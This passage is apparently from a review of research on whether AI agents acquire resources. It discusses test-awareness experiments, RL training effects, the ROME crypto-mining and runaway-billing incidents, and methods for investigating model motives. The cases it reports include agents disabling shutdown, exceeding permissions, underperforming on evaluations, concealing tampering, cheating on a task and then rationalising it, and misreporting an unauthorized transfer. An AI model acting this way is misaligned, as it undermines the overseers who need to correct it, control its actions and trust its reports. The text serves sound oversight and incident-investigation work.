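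Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the explained behavior, with most models between 30% and 70%. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* points out that a different list of features could have given a different split, so the result doesn't mean that models are half strategic. For example, adding another effective instruction to the non-strategic group would have lowered the strategic share without any change in the models.

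Giving the agent a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behavior by about 1.5. Whether the behavior would work had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive such behavior.

This seems to conflict with *Instrumental Choices*, where models almost never took a permitted shortcut when it was made useless. One possible reason is that Järviniemi and colleagues described threats and conflicts over several paragraphs but often gave only subtle signs of whether an action would work, which models may have missed.

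The two experiments also differed in what the actions were useful for. The shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* helped with a task the user had assigned, while most of the actions in the AISI study, such as hiding a message about the AI's future, served an outcome that no user had requested. Models may respond strongly to what helps their assigned task and only weakly to what would help a goal of their own. That would suggest that they acquire resources for the task rather than from a drive to accumulate, but this is an inference from two studies that differed in many other ways.

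Only one of the AISI environments was directly about computing resources. In it, a user asked an assistant to send an email opposing the purchase of graphics processors, and failing to send it counted as unsanctioned behavior. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always complied unless the scenario included a goal conflict. When they didn't comply, they often asked the user for clarification. Failures to send the email may therefore reflect caution about a contentious message rather than an attempt by the agent to protect its supply of processors.

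The researchers also adjusted the environments to produce more misbehavior, because early versions typically produced none. They tested these adjustments on random combinations of features to avoid favoring any one explanation. This makes comparisons between features more reliable, but the absolute rates are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday use.

### Whether training strengthens acquisition

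*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) asks whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals, and introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts on topics such as a model evading shutdown or running copies of itself. Comparing finished models can't settle the question, because models from different developers differ in much more than their use of reinforcement learning.

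Alparslan and colleagues used these prompts in the OLMo-3 study described earlier, in which power-seeking reasoning peaked early in reinforcement learning and then declined. But much of the total rise came before reinforcement learning began, when the share of answers with such reasoning went from 25.0% after the model learned to imitate example answers to 38.2% after a further stage that trained it to prefer some answers over others.

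The further rise during reinforcement learning amounts to only six prompts and could easily be chance. The later fall is more convincing, because between the imitation stage and the end of training, 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning and only 3 started to. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

The fall may have occurred because the training rewarded correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, where seeking power rarely helps. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer could also explain it. If training led the model to reason for longer, more of its answers may have been cut off before it reached a plan, leaving less for a judge to object to.

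The scores also depended on which model judged the answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed on 69% of answers on average and 88% at the end of training. At the peak they agreed on only 55%, which is little better than chance for a yes-or-no judgment, so the peak's exact height is unreliable.

Someone who judges only written answers can also be wrong about what an agent would do. One prompt asks the model how it would handle skeptics at a climate conference, and invites it to include steps that people might not notice. A model may describe a devious plan because the prompt invites one, yet never carry one out when it has real tools. An agent can also act badly and write a reassuring report. In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorized transfer as approved by the finance department, so a judge who read only that report would have seen nothing wrong.

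None of the six topics in InstrumentalEval is specifically about gathering resources, so the decline is even weaker evidence about acquisition than about power-seeking in general. A better experiment would test successive versions of the same model on tasks like the budget one.

Research on training dynamics suggests that acquisition might grow when it tends to accompany success. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks and requests broad access in 20 of them. If 15 of those 20 attempts succeed and 40 of the other 80 do, broad requests occur in 20% of all attempts but 27% of successful ones. Training that reinforces the successful attempts will make broad requests more common, even if nobody intended to reward them.

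*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar effect inside a model trained on school arithmetic. The direction in which an internal feature changed was associated with whether it was correlated with reward at the start, even though the reward depended only on correct answers. The experiment lasted only 20 training steps and didn't involve acquiring anything.

The variety of training tasks may also affect which strategies an agent learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* derives a similar hypothesis from a simpler model.

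Suppose a trick raises the success rate by 30 percentage points in one environment and does nothing elsewhere, while a general strategy raises it by 2 points everywhere. The trick helps more if the agent trains only in that environment, but if the agent trains equally in 100 environments, including that one, the trick's average benefit is 0.3 points and the general strategy's is still 2.

Getting more access or computing power could be a general strategy, since resources help with many tasks, so training on varied tasks might make an agent more inclined to acquire them. This extends van der Weij and colleagues' prediction from seeking reward to seeking resources. It holds only if extra resources improve success in training.

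Training also wouldn't necessarily strengthen accumulation. If every attempt starts afresh, a resource saved for a later task never earns reward. Training then favors getting resources for the current task, and perhaps a habit of getting them. Accumulation could still become more common if it tended to occur alongside useful behavior. Training would reward it more directly if resources carried over from one task to the next, as they might for an agent that runs a simulated business for months.

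### When models suspect a test

The main limit on all these experiments is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by making their tasks look like ordinary office work, and found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of the 1,680 runs. But they could search only the models' visible text, and suspicion may go unstated or appear only in reasoning that the developer encrypts.

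Suspicion of being tested has become much more common in some newer models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and neither necessarily changes what the model does. Still, few cases clearly show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

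Suppose a model this suspicious took no shortcuts in 168 runs, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did in *Instrumental Choices*. If suspicion had no effect on its behavior, we could be 95% confident that its true rate of taking shortcuts was below about 1.8%. If suspicion always stopped it from taking shortcuts, only the seven or so runs without suspicion would be informative, and zero shortcuts in seven runs is compatible with a rate as high as 35%.

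The truth probably lies between these extremes, but researchers often don't know where. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that examine the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a related disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation.

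The problem is worst for agents that seek resources for later use, which these experiments most need to find. Such an agent has a strong reason to behave well in a test, because getting caught could prevent it from gathering more. An agent that takes shortcuts only to finish its task may have little reason to hide them. Low rates are therefore better evidence against careless shortcuts than against careful accumulation.

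Comparing versions of the same task partly controls for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the model is equally suspicious whether or not a shortcut is useful, suspicion alone can't explain why it takes the shortcut only when it is useful. But suspicion can vary between versions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that several strategic features, including whether an action would work, changed how often Claude 4.5 models mentioned a test. In *Instrumental Choices*, the clear cases of suspicion came mostly from Gemini 3.1 Pro when the official route was blocked, and the model usually refused the shortcut in those runs. The increase from 4 to 37 might therefore have been larger if the blocked route had looked less like a test.

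A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated is a weaker reason to dismiss its bad behavior than it may seem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated.

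## Diagnosing incidents

After an incident, an investigator usually has one run, incomplete records, and headlines that already suggest a motive, whereas an experimenter can choose what an agent knows and run it hundreds of times. In one recent incident, an agent mined cryptocurrency without being asked to, and many people concluded that it wanted money. Another incident, in which an agent spent about $50,000 trying to repair one corrupted value in a company's accounts, is much easier to diagnose.

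### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduced ROME, an AI agent built by researchers linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The paper describes how a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer earns coins by doing calculations for a digital currency's network. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the alerts recurred across several runs, at times when an agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

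According to the paper, the agent diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining and made unauthorized network connections. Nobody had prompted it to mine, and the tasks didn't require it. The team called these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning.

That phrase is hard to interpret, because an instrumental action is a means to some further goal, while a side effect is something the agent wasn't aiming at. The team doesn't name a goal that the mining could have served. Automated tests graded many of ROME's training tasks, and coins would have helped it pass them only if it could spend them on something useful.

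News reports in March 2026 made the incident sound more deliberate. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggests a purposeful escape. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* offers a less dramatic explanation, that reinforcement learning had encouraged the agent to explore sequences of actions. Some readers went further and concluded that the agent wanted money to help it finish its task. These accounts all rely on the same few paragraphs of the paper, so they add no new evidence.

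### A conflicting account

A later statement, posted on the social network X and attributed to the team, gave a more ordinary explanation. A model auditing a server to find the cause of its abnormal processor use went beyond its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner as an example of a suspicious process. Hidden mining software is a common cause of unexplained processor use, so a model investigating the problem could easily have thought of it.

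If this is right, the agent wanted something that looked like a miner, and it had no interest in the coins. The mining would be waste caused by misreading the task.

Both accounts say that nobody asked for the mining, but they conflict on most of the details.

| Question | *Let It Flow* | Later statement |
|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Not given | An audit of abnormal processor use |
| Was the mining real? | Yes, it took graphics processors away from training | The model simulated a miner |
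| Did the activity reach beyond the sandbox, the agent's closed test environment? | Yes | No |
| How did the team find out? | From firewall alerts that it first took for an ordinary security incident | Safety monitoring caught it immediately |
| How often did it happen? | Violations recurred across several runs | The statement describes one task |

The two accounts may describe different events. According to the statement, the team would use the incident as a negative example in future training, but the paper, published months earlier, already describes building safety data in response to what happened. The statement may also cover only one of the many episodes behind the paper's account. An audit of processor use could explain the mining but doesn't obviously explain the unauthorized connections.

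The agent may not have been ROME. The team describes the incident in a section on how it collected training data, some of which came from recording other models as they worked on tasks. But the same passage mentions reinforcement learning records, which suggests the agent was ROME. If another model did the mining, ROME's training can't explain it.

### Records that would decide between them

The paper's account includes no task prompts or logs from the flagged episodes. The prompts would be the easiest place to start. If they showed that the agent was asked to audit processor use, the later statement would be much more credible. If it was asked instead to fix a bug in a web page, it would be hard to see why it would stage a suspicious process.

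The most useful evidence may be the account that was to receive the coins. If the agent had entered a made-up account, or one copied from a manual, it could not have collected anything, which would fit a simulation. If it had opened an account and saved the key where a later session could find it, that would be strong evidence of accumulation. An account belonging to an employee or a known criminal would suggest that a person was responsible. The alerts match the agent's tool calls, so the activity went through the agent, but the agent could have been following malicious instructions hidden in a file it had read.

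Processor records would show whether any real mining took place, and firewall records would show whether traffic left the sandbox. If the two accounts describe the same episode, at most one of them can be right on each point.

The rewards for each episode would help test the paper's suggestion that training produced the behavior. If episodes with mining scored higher than others, training could have reinforced the mining. If they scored no higher and mining didn't become more common over time, reinforcement learning probably wasn't the cause.

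The agent's reasoning just before it started mining would also help, especially if it mentioned the audit. The later statement puts the model's purpose in quotation marks, so it may be quoting this reasoning. The quoted words would be weaker evidence if the model wrote them after someone asked what it was doing.

Without these records, nobody outside the team can tell whether the agent produced any coins, who could have spent them, or whether the statement and the paper describe the same event. Neither account reports that the agent kept or spent anything, so ROME is weak evidence that agents accumulate resources. The innocent explanation is also poorly supported, because it rests on a short statement that contradicts the paper.

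### The accounting agent

Mandiant, Google's cybersecurity consultancy, described the second incident in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) put the incident in the headline of an article for the trade publication Help Net Security, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) retells the case in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

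A financial-services company was using an AI agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for missing data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, at a total cost of about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions.

Several signs point to a failure to stop. The agent kept returning to the same problem without getting closer to a solution. If each call had been a separate attempt, an agent that learned from its failures would have concluded early on that another attempt was unlikely to work. By a common statistical rule of thumb, after 1,000 failures in a row the chance that the next attempt will work is about one in 1,000. At $3.30 a call, another attempt would make sense only if repairing the record was worth more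 than about $3,300.

The agent also kept nothing. It used up the calls as it made them, and Churchill doesn't mention any new accounts, credits or access that could have outlasted the run. The company had given the agent write access to its billing databases in advance. That access would have been valuable to an agent that wanted money, but there is no report that the agent used it to enrich itself.

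These signs don't show whether the model or the program around it kept the loop going. An investigator could check whether the model requested each new call or the program retried failed calls automatically. If the model was responsible, it may have lacked instructions for the situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 guide to investigating incidents, mentions a similar case in which Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool but disobeyed when that tool stopped working. The problem disappeared once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

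Churchill recommends a hard limit that the program checks before each paid call. This would work whichever part was at fault. At the average price, a limit of 200 calls would have kept the bill under $700.

The size of the bill is weak evidence of motive. Mining produces cryptocurrency, which an agent might be able to keep, while the accounting agent spent money on repairs that failed. An investigator looking for accumulation should therefore give more attention to a small amount of mining than to a $50,000 loop.

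### A method for investigating motives

Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) developed a method for finding out why a model did something suspicious. The investigator first reads the model's reasoning from many runs and lists rival explanations for the behavior, then changes the prompt or the environment so that the explanations predict different results. Because nobody knows the true motive, the investigator also looks for other kinds of evidence that support the same answer.

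In one of their cases, DeepSeek R1 seemed to be protecting itself during an arithmetic test. It found a document saying that if it scored above 50%, the developers would not release it and would train it to lose its skill at arithmetic. R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, although the questions were easy for it. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score had these consequences, R1 scored that low in only 5 of 432 runs.

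R1 might have been trying to avoid the retraining, but its reasoning often showed confusion about what the user wanted. According to the prompt, the test was meant to show whether the model could be deployed, and according to the document, models with high scores would not be deployed. R1 sometimes combined the two and concluded that it was supposed to do badly.

The researchers therefore made it clearer that the user wasn't asking for a low score, while leaving the consequences in force. They removed the sentence about deployment and made the document longer. In one version they also marked the section on consequences as meant only for developers. In another they moved it to a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied. Low scores fell to 6.5% in the first version and 4.2% in the second. In the second version, low scores by OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero.

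This is good evidence that confusion caused most of R1's low scores. It is less conclusive about self-protection, because both versions also made the threat less prominent. A model that cared about being retrained might have scored higher because it paid less attention to the threat. Another problem is that the researchers couldn't read o3's full reasoning.

In an earlier attempt to remove the confusion, the researchers only added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability. R1 still scored low in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning showed that it had read the new sentence but gave the document more weight, so the confusion remained. Without that reasoning, an investigator could easily have mistaken the low scores for a determined effort to avoid retraining.

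The list of explanations should include some that would be unusual in a person. In another case, R1 found a note saying that someone had tampered with an evaluation to keep AI out of weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of R1, and in 7.4% when it came from an employee. Singh and colleagues think R1 did this to be consistent with its earlier self. An agent might similarly renew a credential because notes from a previous session show that it did so before. This would look like accumulation even if the agent had no later use for the credential in mind.

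*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the method to separate mistakes from misalignment. A harmful action is a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. An investigator of excess resource use has to ask separately what the resource was for. An agent could keep a credential for future jobs while sincerely believing that its user would approve. That would be accumulation by mistake, and clearer instructions might be enough to stop it.

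### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that models solving mathematics problems sometimes disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. This behavior looked like self-preservation, which the theory of instrumental convergence predicts along with resource acquisition.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced the shutdown resistance to conflicting instructions. The models had to finish the problems and allow the shutdown, but the prompt didn't make clear which mattered more. Kroiz and Singh, who summarize the investigation, say the resistance vanished when the instructions explicitly gave priority to the shutdown. It didn't return even when the researchers told a model that they would wipe and replace it. If self-preservation had been the main cause, that threat should have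 increased the resistance.

These models may still have had a weak preference for staying on, one that affects what they do when their instructions conflict but not when they have a clear order. In practice, though, a model that complies with a clear order is much less worrying than one that doesn't. The accounting agent could be tested the same way, by telling it to stop after a tool fails and checking whether it does.

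*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists this investigation among ten cases in which alarming behavior turned out to have a more benign explanation. These cases justify some initial doubt about claims that a model is scheming, but they are not a random sample, and they include older models whose mistakes newer models may not make. Some of the benign explanations are also not reassuring. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was so eager to complete its users' tasks that it took risks they would not have approved. An agent like that could acquire far too much access without any interest in accumulating it.

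A similar explanation may fail for another model. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on the same method, found that frontier models were strategic when they exploited flaws in a task's scoring, while weaker models were not. A capable model with bad intentions would also prefer to act where it had an innocent explanation. A security audit would provide one, so evidence that ROME was doing an audit would make accumulation less likely but would not rule it out.

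### What an agent's own explanation is worth

Asking the agent why it did something takes little effort, and the answer can suggest explanations the investigator had missed. But the answer is weak evidence of the actual cause.

Singh and colleagues gave Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024. After each guess, a program reported whether the number was higher or lower, but 30% of these reports were wrong. The program's code revealed which file contained the answer. Kimi cheated by reading the file in 76.8% of runs. It cheated less often when the reports were more accurate, and in 8.1% of runs when they were always right. Most of the cheating therefore depended on how much the shortcut helped.

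After runs in which Kimi had cheated, Singh and colleagues asked it whether reading the file was a legitimate solution. It said yes about 80% of the time. When they described the same act in the third person, it never said yes. Kimi could therefore recognize the act as illegitimate, so its defense of its own conduct isn't good evidence that it had misunderstood the rules. Singh and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of rationalization. Another possible explanation is that Kimi was continuing an argument it had already made in the conversation, which would make its answer no more reliable.

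An investigator could ask an agent that has kept a credential to judge that act twice, once as its own and once as another agent's. If the agent approves both times, it may believe that keeping credentials is allowed. If it approves only when the act is its own, the investigator should give its explanation less weight. Neither result shows what the agent wanted the credential for.

A model can also give true reasons but misrepresent how much each one mattered. In another experiment, Kimi K2.5 was editing an email to investors when it discovered that the company's main client was using the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. It added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers asked it to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors in all the runs with a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. But removing the ethical problem reduced warnings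 to 35% of runs, about three times the effect of any other single change. When the model had to rank its reasons, it most often put human rights first, which fits the experimental results better. An investigator should therefore ask for a ranking, because a model asked only to justify its actions will probably list every respectable reason it can.

An agent's denial is weak evidence too. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as secret political loyalties, and not to admit them when asked directly. Because of that training, the models don't show how often ordinary agents lie about their motives, but they do show that an agent can have a consistent tendency and deny it.

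Self-reports still carry some information. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* describes versions of GPT-4.1 that became broadly harmful after training on wrong answers or insecure code, and recovered after further training. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with the harmfulness of their output, with correlations between the measures ranging from 0.79 to 0.90. The study does not establish whether the models were examining themselves or had learned a self-description along with the behavior. Such ratings might help identify a model with a general problem, but they are little help in explaining why an agent made a particular request.

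Reasoning written before an action is usually better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because it could have influenced the action. An investigator can test whether it did by removing the stated reason and letting the model continue. When Singh and colleagues repeatedly removed R1's remarks about the earlier copy of itself, R1 concealed the tampering in 33.0% of runs, compared with 46.9% when the remarks were left in. The remarks had some effect, but most of the concealment continued without them.

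### Investigating one suspicious run

Suppose the Lisbon agent's owner discovers that its workspace-wide credential still works a week after it answered the question about the holiday. The owner should first copy the records and then revoke the credential, since limiting the damage doesn't require knowing the motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that an investigator needs at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. The replies from outside services are also worth saving, because a calendar or website may have changed by the time of a rerun. The investigation can then go in this order:

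1. Establish who set the defaults. The permission records should show whether the agent requested the credential or an administrator granted it. The investigator should also check whether the platform offered anything narrower, whether the harness renews credentials automatically, and whether a user or an installed skill told the agent to keep its access. If the agent had no part in choosing or renewing the credential, the investigator can correct the settings and look separately at what the agent did with the access.

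2. Work out what would have been enough, given what the agent knew at the time. For the Lisbon question, that was one web search and permission to see when the employee was free. If this narrower permission was available and the agent never tried it, the broader request needs another explanation.

3. Find out what the agent kept. The investigator should look for credentials, accounts, copied data, stored funds, saved notes and scheduled jobs, and check whether a later session could find and use them. Like renewing a credential after the task has ended, saving one in a note for the next session is much stronger evidence of accumulation than simply failing to return it. If the agent kept nothing, as seems to be the case with the accounting agent, the investigator can usually concentrate on why it didn't stop.

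4. Rerun the task with different incentives. The investigator can use the test proposed earlier for the Lisbon agent, which removes the present need for the credential and compares one that lasts with one that expires. If the agent requests the lasting credential in 15 of 50 runs and the expiring one in 3 of 50, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the difference points to accumulation. If it requests both equally often, the earlier table of predictions suggests habit, and the next test is to remove the familiar permission form.

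The order of changes within the rerun matters because a strong cause can hide a weaker one. In the investor email experiment, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden at first reduced warnings only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced them from 19% to 3%. Similarly, an agent that needs a credential for its current task will probably request it however long the credential lasts, so any interest in using it later may show only when the task no longer requires it.

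Rare behavior may not reappear if the investigator restarts the whole task. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 attempts at the number game. But when Singh and colleagues restarted it from the first paragraph of its reasoning in one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. Restarting shortly before the suspicious action can therefore provide enough cases to study. The resulting rate applies only from that point on, so the investigator still needs complete reruns to estimate how often the agent reaches it.

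Before interpreting these results, the investigator should read some of the agent's reasoning to check that it understood the changes and didn't treat the rerun as a test. If the saved records are too incomplete for a rerun, the first three steps can still show who was responsible for the access and what the agent kept, but the report should leave the motive open.
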